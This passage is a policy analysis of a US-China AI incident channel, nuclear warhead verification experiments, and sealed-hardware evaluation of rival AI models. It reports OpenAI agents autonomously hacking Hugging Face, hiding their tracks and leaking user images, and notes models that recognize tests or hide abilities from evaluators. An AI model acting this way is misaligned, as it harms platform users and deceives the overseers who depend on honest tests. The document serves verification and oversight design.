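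This would not expose an event that never entered the logs, or one that someone deleted before the hour was up. B also could not force A to open the logs, but a refusal would be much more telling than ordinary silence. Each side could also sign a statement every three months that it had no unreported incidents, so that anyone who later uncovered one could prove the statement false.

### The channel between the United States and China

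The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the talks did not continue after the change of American administration because they relied on general diplomats and White House staff, who had neither technical expertise in advanced models nor authority over them.

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then told journalists that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only discussions "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover US export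 controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

It accepted within a week. On September 26, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same wording but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI".

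Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline or lists what a notice must contain. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, on November 17, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

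In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go beyond notification, but sharing a method is a much smaller step than sharing a model's test results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation in areas including super intelligence. The account does not mention the incident channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that the two leaders remained far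 apart on wider rules.

The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Xinhua account contains only Xi's more general remark about human control.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
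| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Change of terminology | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention; the text uses "AI" |
| Military decisions | Leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention of such an agreement |

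Both sides have confirmed the dialogue and the channel in writing, but only the American side has reported an agreement on military decisions. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was operating or had been used. Governments could keep alerts confidential, so their silence does not prove that they have sent none.

### A notice about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of about 700 AI agents from OpenAI, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI disclosed the incident that month. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) link the incident to growing calls for independent safety tests and common global standards. OpenAI also paused training on its new models but largely restarted after strengthening its safeguards, according to the Center for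 American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The center, a Washington think tank, wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident and let the Chinese side ask questions.

Whether an agreement would have required a notice in July depends on its wording. A rule like the 1971 one, limited to incidents that could start a war, would probably not have applied. A rule like the 1986 one would have applied if the incident could have had significant effects across a border. That seems likely, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models on Hugging Face and would want to know whether an intruder had altered them. A rule about AI systems entering outside computers without permission would clearly have covered the incident, without anyone having to estimate the harm first.

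The table lists what the United States could have told China. The deadlines are illustrative and run from the moment OpenAI had good reason to suspect a break-in.

| Deadline | What the notice would say | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | An American company's AI agents have broken into an outside platform; whether they are still active; any Chinese systems they may have reached; how to recognize and block them; whom to call | The model's name, size and training; the task the agents had; how the company noticed |
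| 3 days | Roughly how many agents took part; what they copied or changed; whether any model weights escaped; whether the affected software is now safe | Users' identities; working details of any security flaw that remains open |
| 30 days, then updates | The general cause; what the company changed; corrections to earlier notices | The design of the new safeguards; full logs, which stay under their fingerprints |

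The first notice would be the most valuable to China, and it would need to include almost no information about how the model works. Its main purpose would be to show that the intrusion was an accident, not an American government operation. China could not confirm that from the notice alone, but a prompt warning with accurate instructions for blocking the agents would be reasonable evidence of good faith.

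Security flaws are harder to handle. If the agents had used an unpatched flaw, describing it to China might help its government attack other systems, but keeping quiet would leave Chinese companies exposed. The United States could tell the software's maker first, then give China a way to protect its systems without explaining how the attack worked. However, a skilled analyst can sometimes work out a flaw from its fix.

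Any notice will unavoidably reveal something about capabilities. The notice here would have revealed that an American company had agents capable of breaking into a major platform, but OpenAI made the incident public anyway, so telling China would have given away little more. If an incident happened entirely inside a company, a notice might be the rival's first sign of a new capability, and the temptation to stay silent would be much stronger.

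The early notices would also have been incomplete. Investigations found that the agents had tried to cover their tracks, according to a Straits Times headline linked in Lim and Kok's article. In late September, Fortune, which also carried *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported in a headline that the agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. An agreement should therefore let a government correct an honest mistake in an early notice without penalty. The risk of a cover-up is also why the machine that fingerprints the logs has to be out of the AI's reach.

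A government can't warn a rival about an incident it doesn't know about. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fifteen days would be far too long if AI agents were still breaking into computers. Each country would need to require companies to report within hours, and to authorize an official to notify the other country without waiting for every agency to approve.

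### Mistrust and unanswered calls

China and the United States have had direct lines before, with poor results. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach Chinese officials in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

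Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an AI alert system requires both countries to accept that they are vulnerable, but not to trust each other. He suggests naming contacts, classifying incidents and agreeing on emergency procedures in advance. The Center for American Progress also argues that self-interest is enough. In its view, China's leaders probably worry less about their own laboratories than about an American company that releases a model too early under pressure from competitors and investors. An uncontrolled system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

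This answers the doubt for urgent warnings, which a country can act on by checking its own systems. It does not help much when a rival reports nothing, because the country still needs outside evidence or sealed records to know whether the rival has hidden an incident.

### Who would answer

Asia Society thinks the governments' internal organization may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know how to test advanced models often lack the authority to make decisions, while decision-makers often lack the expertise. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has most of the government's experience testing these models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. Its new director lost the job after four days in April 2026 because the White House objected to his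 previous work at Anthropic.

Responsibility for AI in China is also spread across many ministries, security services and technical bodies, none of which has clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. An American expert might therefore have no obvious counterpart in Beijing, or might reach someone who understood the warning but could not act on it. Asia Society concludes that support from the two leaders alone produces "a channel rather than a process". It expects that establishing a combination of technical contacts, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures will take at least one to two years of work.

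That is a serious problem for a broad dialogue, but a basic alert system could start sooner. It needs around-the-clock staff, a standard form and a list of experts to call. The United States and the Soviet Union created centers for this purpose in 1987 and used them to exchange treaty notices. Asia Society recommends starting with risks both governments already recognize, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

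Companies are the other missing participants. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system would be easy to set up, but he questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. He also expects it to do little to reduce competition, since companies on both sides will keep looking for an advantage.

### The dispute over copied models

On September 8, less than two weeks before the American proposal, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

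The dispute affects the definition of an incident. The United States could call large-scale copying a security threat and use the channel to complain about it, and China could do the same with export controls. According to the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television set out two conditions for talks around the beginning of September, the first of which was to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The center accepts this principle and proposes starting with a narrow definition that the two sides could widen later. A definition based on loss of control would exclude both copying and export controls, which the governments could keep disputing elsewhere.

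The second condition was that American rules apply equally to American companies. The broadcaster wanted the United States to investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The center replies that much of this is already happening. State prosecutors are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and a law in Illinois will require independent audits of advanced models from January 2028. But neither the investigation nor the law gives China a right to see the findings, so they only partly meet a demand for reciprocal treatment.

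### Using the channel as a tactic

A government could also misuse the channel. It might send a vague warning to make its rival shut down a valuable system, ask follow-up questions to learn about the rival's model, or report a minor incident to draw attention away from a major one. It could stop answering in protest over an unrelated issue. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

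Careful design can limit some of these tactics. A standard form would require the sender to state what it observed and how confident it is, and sealed logs would let the receiver ask for evidence later. The agreement could allow questions about how to stop an incident but not about how the model was built. Regular test messages, like those Washington and Moscow exchange on their hotline, would show that the connection works and make a deliberate shutdown obvious.

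No design can force a government to answer an alert, but the two countries could at least keep the alert line separate from the wider dialogue, so that canceling a meeting because of a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports would not also cut off warnings. Their September statements describe the two as separate arrangements, which makes this possible.

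## Experiments in confirming a warhead without learning its design

A government that receives an incident notice has to take much of it on trust. Physicists who work on nuclear disarmament have tried to find ways for a state to prove a claim about an object without letting its rival examine it. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains that if two countries agreed to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to be sure that the host, the country that owns the warheads, was not dismantling mock-ups while keeping the real ones at a secret site. But the inspectors must not learn what a warhead contains or how it is built, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others get the bomb, and a rival who knew the design might find weaknesses in the host's deterrent.

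Warhead confirmation comes as close as any other tested method to checking a rival without revealing its capabilities. Past treaties avoided the need to confirm warheads by counting missiles and bombers instead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of warheads under an arms control agreement with another state. The evidence therefore comes from laboratories and exercises.

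### Attributes, templates and information barriers

An attribute check tests whether an object has non-secret properties that both sides have agreed on, such as containing more than a set mass of plutonium. A template check compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that a host that knows the attribute thresholds also knows exactly how far it can cheat and still pass. If the threshold is 2 kilograms, a host could remove 1.4 kilograms from a component that should contain 3.5 and still pass. A template check could catch that and also distinguish one type of warhead from another, but measurements of the reference warhead are secret.

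An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that hides such measurements. It compares them with the agreed standard inside a closed box and shows only a pass or a fail. The host needs to know that the box does not leak information, and the inspector needs to know that nobody has rigged the result. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, calls these demands "seemingly contradictory", because the more an instrument hides, the less an inspector can see of how it works.

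### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency studied how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) states that they considered every possible way of measuring the material and found that each could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose attribute checks with an information barrier to hide that data. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) lists the three attributes the system would check: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. The three parties never developed a version for uranium.

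The two governments lost interest before the equipment was ready, but their scientists kept working on it. A Russian nuclear laboratory in Sarov built a system called AVNG under a contract with American laboratories. It used neutrons to estimate the mass of the plutonium and gamma rays to identify its isotopes, forms of an element with different atomic weights. Green lights meant that the container held plutonium, that there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

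In *AVNG System Demonstration*, Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe a three-day trial in June 2009. The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area, so they watched the measurements on video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and then looked for it in the video. They also telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. At one point the Americans chose which plutonium source to measure next.

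The system had an open mode, which displayed all the data, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. Grooves cut into a container signalled to the system that the contents were not secret. On the last day, the operators measured a source in open mode, filled in the groove, and measured the same source again in secure mode. The observers could therefore check the instrument on known material before relying on its lights.

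AVNG showed the correct lights every time, including for a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It also shut down when someone opened a door during a secure measurement. But every item was a test source rather than a weapon component. Kondratov and colleagues also describe no measurement of the most difficult source available, which weighed 2 kilograms and had a ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes another trial, in which American experts used an information barrier to show Russian experts the attributes of a classified plutonium item.

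The harder problem was deciding who should supply the instrument. Shea expected the host country to manufacture it, so inspectors would receive it from the country they were checking. He called authentication the agency's most challenging task. If the agency supplied the instrument instead, Mayhew notes, the host would test it by secret methods and might reject it without giving a reason or even returning it. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could show that this would satisfy everyone.

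### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. They designed an information barrier together, and each country built a prototype. A green light meant the declared material was present, and the unit then deleted its data.

Norway and the United Kingdom tried both prototypes in an exercise in Norway in June 2009, described in their 2010 paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*. The countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear state dismantling a bomb and Britain sending the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Both prototypes worked, but the host supplied all the equipment in the high-security area, and the exercise skipped authenticating it.

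In December 2010 Norway sent inspectors to a British nuclear weapons site. The British team would not provide building plans or discuss how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether the host might fool the detector or get around the seals. They left with an incomplete picture of the site. An instrument that protects the warhead's secrets can still fail to convince inspectors if the host also withholds information about the building and the container.

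Norway and the United Kingdom tested an improved barrier at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, on several hundred grams of plutonium at a time, and on internationally recognized standard samples in 2014. Their *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the system could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The two countries were still working out how to interpret a green light for an unknown object in the field.

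Modern electronics make trust harder. Kowitt and colleagues note that a chip may contain millions of components about 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so neither side can rule out a hidden circuit. In the British-Norwegian design, an inspector can ask the host to replace any module and then take the original away to examine it.

In another method, the inspecting side supplies n copies of an instrument, and the host takes n − 2 of them apart and keeps two for use. If the inspecting side has rigged two of ten copies, the chance that the host keeps both is 2/(10 × 9), or 1 in 45. The host would keep a single rigged copy one time in five, so the method protects it much better against cheating that requires both instruments in use to be rigged.

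### A measurement that never contains the secret

An information barrier holds the secret data inside the box. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording them at all. Their protocol, which they published in *Nature* in 2014, adapts the zero-knowledge proof to physical objects.

The protocol uses bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets. When a neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so a detector keeps a running total without any electronics. An inspection would work like this:

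1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from deployed missiles. The host puts it and the item for inspection in sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on a total, say 1,000 bubbles, which is the number a detector would collect with nothing in front of the neutron beam.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of the containers and the positions of the detectors.
4. The host knows that a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles at one of these positions. Out of the inspector's sight, it exposes two detectors to neutrons until each has about 700 bubbles, then covers them.
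5. The inspector decides which of the two detectors to use on the reference and which to use on the inspected item.
6. The host runs the beam on both objects. The two sides then uncover the detectors and count the bubbles.

If both objects are genuine, each detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles. At one position, for example, the secret count might be 550 and the preload 450. The inspector sees the same total everywhere, so they learn nothing about the warhead's shape.

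A false item that lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles would give a total of 1,100, when a genuine item should give about 1,000. Random variation in such counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected total, or 32 here, so the false item's reading is about three standard deviations too high. A genuine item would give a reading that far off, in either direction, only about once in 600 measurements. But the proposed setup has 367 detectors, so there is about a 44 percent chance that a genuine item would produce at least one such reading. The two sides therefore need to judge all the readings together.

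Glaser and colleagues simulated an inspection in which the host had replaced the tungsten rings in a test object with lead. They set the alarm so that 5 percent of genuine items would fail and have to be tested again. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best test missed the false item less than 1 percent of the time.

The preload has to be random too. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in every detector, only the other 300 would vary, and the standard deviation would be about 17 instead of 32. After enough measurements, an inspector could work out the secret count from the scatter. Preloading with neutrons solves this, because the preloaded count then varies around 700 as a real measurement would, and the total scatters like any other count of 1,000.

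### How random choice keeps the host honest

A dishonest host could prepare a detector with 600 bubbles for the false item, since 600 + 400 is also 1,000, and one with 700 for the reference. But the inspector decides which detector goes where, and half the time will swap them. The totals will then be 900 for the reference and 1,100 for the false item. If the swap always exposes the fraud, the host has about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten rounds.

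The host might instead put 650 bubbles in each detector. The totals would then be 950 and 1,050 whichever way the inspector placed the detectors, each only about 1.6 standard deviations from the expected 1,000. The inspector might not detect this from one measurement but would after repeated ones.

Testing more items at once also helps. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider n items, of which only the reference is genuine. The host prepares a matching preload for every false item, so it needs the one genuine preload to land on the reference. The chance of that is 1/n. If the preloads are mixed up, the host may still escape with probability β because of random variation. Its total chance of escaping is at most

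1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

With ten items and β = 0.1, this is 19 percent. A second round with a new random choice would bring it below 4 percent. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves part of the warhead's image in the detectors.

An honest mistake can also leak information about the warhead. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes how a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, examined the protocol. If a container were slightly misaligned, the edges of the warhead's parts could show up in the counts. If the neutron beam failed to switch on, the inspector would see the entire preload and could reconstruct the secret image from it. Inspectors would also want to see the system reject a false item, but the system leaks information when it rejects one. The panel suggested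 shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector would not know which part of the warhead each count came from.

The panel also objected that the protocol only proves that objects match. If the reference were an empty container, a set of identical empty containers would pass. Inspectors would need another reason to believe the reference was a real warhead, and a record of who had handled it since. Taking it from a deployed missile helps, but the host could have planted a fake there. Choosing several warheads from a large missile force and checking that they all match would make this deception harder.

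### Laboratory results

Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement at Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged aluminum and steel cubes in a pattern to stand in for a warhead, hid them under a hood, and used seven preloaded detectors. They measured each arrangement ten times, at about four minutes per run, and added up the counts, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles in each detector.

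| Object under the hood | Chance that a genuine item would differ at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than one in a million billion |
| One steel cube added | Less than one in a million billion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than one in a million billion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 1.3% |

The experiment easily detected large changes, but whether it detects the aluminum substitute depends on the threshold the two sides choose. The substitute would fail if they rejected any result with less than a 5 percent chance of coming from a genuine item, but it would pass if they set the limit at 1 percent. The experiment gives only one combined result for each arrangement, so it does not show how often an inspector would catch each fake. It used a single angle and beam energy and no nuclear material.

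Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hide a warhead's design differently. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed an interactive proof that could confirm both the structure and the composition of a warhead. In a later MIT method, the host puts a metal foil of secret thickness in the neutron beam. The foil absorbs some neutrons, so the inspector cannot tell how much of the absorption is due to the warhead. The inspector can still compare the results for the reference and the inspected item because the host uses the same foil for both.

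In 2026 Kowitt and colleagues combined a foil with an information barrier that has no digital parts. The barrier consists of about 500 ordinary electrical components, each large enough to examine separately, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so their arrival time indicates their energy. The circuit counts neutrons only in two agreed time windows. Uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium suitable for bombs, absorbs neutrons strongly in one window but not the other, so the ratio of the two counts falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises.

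At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. A difference that large, about six standard deviations, would happen by chance about once in a billion comparisons. The result comes from two days when the neutron generator was stable. On another day its output varied by more than 15 percent.

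The test samples were thin, flat pieces of uranium at opposite extremes of enrichment. The team has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The detector, cables and power supply would also need authentication, and someone could still tamper with a simple component before delivery. Even so, both sides can X-ray or cut open the circuit's parts instead of having to check millions of hidden transistors.

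Chinese scientists are working on the problem too. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with a zero-knowledge protocol. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presented a software prototype for tracking declared warheads with hash commitments and digital zero-knowledge proofs. The prototype combines hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that neither country has to rely only on the other's.

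### From warheads to AI models

Comparison with an agreed reference should work even better for AI, because a model is a file and its fingerprint can show whether two copies are identical, without any noisy counts to interpret. The rivals would still need a trustworthy reference. They could take it from the servers that a developer's customers or researchers are using, much as inspectors would take a warhead from a deployed missile. This would be weaker evidence, because a developer can serve the approved model to customers and run another one elsewhere, whereas a state that puts a dummy on a missile gives up a working weapon.

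Random choice would also carry over to AI verification. A prover could prepare several sealed tests, and the verifier could decide at the last moment which to run on the reference and which on the model in use. The Sandia panel expected each warhead measurement to take tens of minutes to hours, and thought more than a few dozen per warhead would be impractical. An automated AI test could run thousands of times, which would give a cheater much less chance of passing by luck.

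An advanced AI model can't run on 500 resistors and transistors, so the chips that run it will remain too complex to inspect piece by piece. But a device that only compares two fingerprints could be much simpler. Rivals could also borrow AVNG's two modes by first running a sealed testing system on a public model with all the results displayed, then hiding everything except the verdict when they test a secret model.

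Confirming a model's identity protects the verifier for much less time than confirming a warhead's. Inspectors can seal a warhead in its container and follow it until workers take it apart, but a developer can copy or retrain a model at any time.

An AI model might recognize a test and behave differently, which a warhead cannot do. A host in a disarmament deal has an incentive to pass off a harmless object as a weapon, whereas a developer under a capability threshold has an incentive to pass off a dangerous model as harmless. A template check can show that the model in use matches the approved one, but not that the approved model is harmless.

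## Testing a rival's model inside sealed hardware

Before a rival can check that a developer is running the approved model, someone has to test the model and approve it. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the tester wants to keep its test questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the problem of "mutual privacy".

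If the tester sends its questions to the developer's public service, the developer can read them. A company and an evaluator in the same country can sign a contract in which the company promises not to keep the questions. Rival states could not rely on such a contract, and it would not prevent accidental leaks anyway. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. A leak can also make a dangerous model look safe, because a developer that knew the test could train its model to hide its true ability, or to behave safely only on those questions (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025).

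A trusted execution environment can protect both secrets at once, with far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, if both sides trust the chip.

### An attestable audit, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for such tests at the University of Cambridge. If A is the developer and B is the tester, it works like this:

1. If A's model is too large to test in full, A first loads it into a sealed environment that makes a smaller copy by rounding the weights. The hardware signs a statement linking the copy's fingerprint to the original's.
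2. For the test, a fresh sealed environment starts up from a program that both sides can read. It creates a new pair of keys, and the hardware signs a statement containing the public key and the program's fingerprint.
3. A and B each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on.
4. A encrypts its model, and B encrypts its questions and test code, so that only this environment can open them.
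5. The environment runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that keeps A's and B's code from interfering with the main program.
6. The test code produces one overall result. The hardware signs a statement linking that result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test code. The statement goes into a public log, and the environment shuts down.
7. When A later offers the model to users, another sealed environment compares the model's fingerprint with the log and shuts down if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and its test result.

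Even if A owns the machine, it cannot open B's questions, because the private key exists only inside the sealed environment.

A also needs protection from B's test code. If that code could report a ten-digit score, it could hide about 33 bits of information about the model in the digits on every run. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on a result format that leaves very little room for hidden messages, such as pass or fail, or a whole number from 0 to 100.

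### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, in a sealed environment that supports only ordinary processors. They tested a lower-precision copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum tests summarizing news articles, and ToxicChat includes attempts to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same copy on ordinary processors without the sealing, and a higher-precision version on a graphics processor.

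| | Sealed, ordinary processor | Unsealed, ordinary processor | Unsealed, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Sealing slowed the model by only about 10 percent but doubled the cost, because it required a larger machine. Most of the remaining gap comes from using ordinary processors. Altogether, the sealed test cost about 48 times as much as the one on a graphics processor. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the two unsealed versions.)

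If test X required 100,000 tokens, the prototype would take about 15 hours and cost less than $6. Two rivals could easily afford an occasional test like that, but a much larger model would not fit in this hardware. Newer graphics processors, such as Nvidia's H100, also have a sealed mode, and Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5 percent for its computing overhead.

Rounding the weights probably explains part of the drop in the MMLU score from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. A drop like that would matter for a capability threshold, because a model slightly above the threshold might score below it once its weights are rounded.

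### Trials with real secrets

In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tried a sealed test with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for sharing secret data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret model and secret data. Setting up, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that time.

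On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trials with real secrets in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, running on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

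Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, but neither wants code it cannot read to run alongside its secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts. The sealed environment checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying numbers. If none of those functions can send data out of the environment, the hidden code can't either.

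The Gemini trial did not fully meet this standard. Google's software relies on some in-house functions that would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so the testers could not inspect all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the operating software to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

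A friendly nonprofit can reasonably accept these gaps in a first trial, but a rival should not. Google developed the model, owned the data center and vouched that the environment was sealed, so the testers had to rely partly on its word that it hadn't copied their questions.

AVERI's staff also read Gemini's replies to judge them. That does little harm with a model that anyone can use, but a rival state that read an unreleased model's answers about cyberattacks might learn how capable the model was and how to carry out the attacks. Rivals would do better to have an automated judge grade the replies inside the sealed environment. They would need to test the judge beforehand, since neither side could read the replies to correct the judge's mistakes.

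Trask and colleagues give no test scores, so the trial is evidence about whether the procedure works, not how safe Gemini is. They found that the legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing. Other organizations are working on similar tests. NIST, the US standards agency, announced in March 2026 that it would use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data. In August, Google and MLCommons launched a sealed service for testing medical AI on patient records (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*).

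The largest models remain harder to test. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 2 terabytes of weights would need at least 25 of them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes sealed hardware as generally impractical for models of that size. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model's design.

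Companies have a commercial reason to solve these problems, because some customers want to use AI without showing their data to the company that runs it. On November 25, OpenAI said it was testing sealed hardware with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The service is meant to run OpenAI's most powerful models, which suggests that model size may not be an obstacle for much longer.

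### Is the tested model the one in use?

After a test, a developer can alter how its product behaves without changing the weights. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, distinguishes a model from the system a developer builds around it. That system may include hidden instructions, safety filters, search tools and rules for which model answers a request.

In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall asked whether outsiders could tell if a company had made such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models online: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One researcher answered 29 questions about each company, using only public documents and the access available to any customer, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. For questions on which every company scored zero, they searched specifically for counterexamples.

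| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models version names or dates | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a way to request a fixed version | 5 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model in use is the tested one | 0 |

Most of the companies publish serious safety tests, but outsiders cannot match the results to the model that answers customers. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its service offers versions with dates in their names. The report does not show which of these produced which result. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

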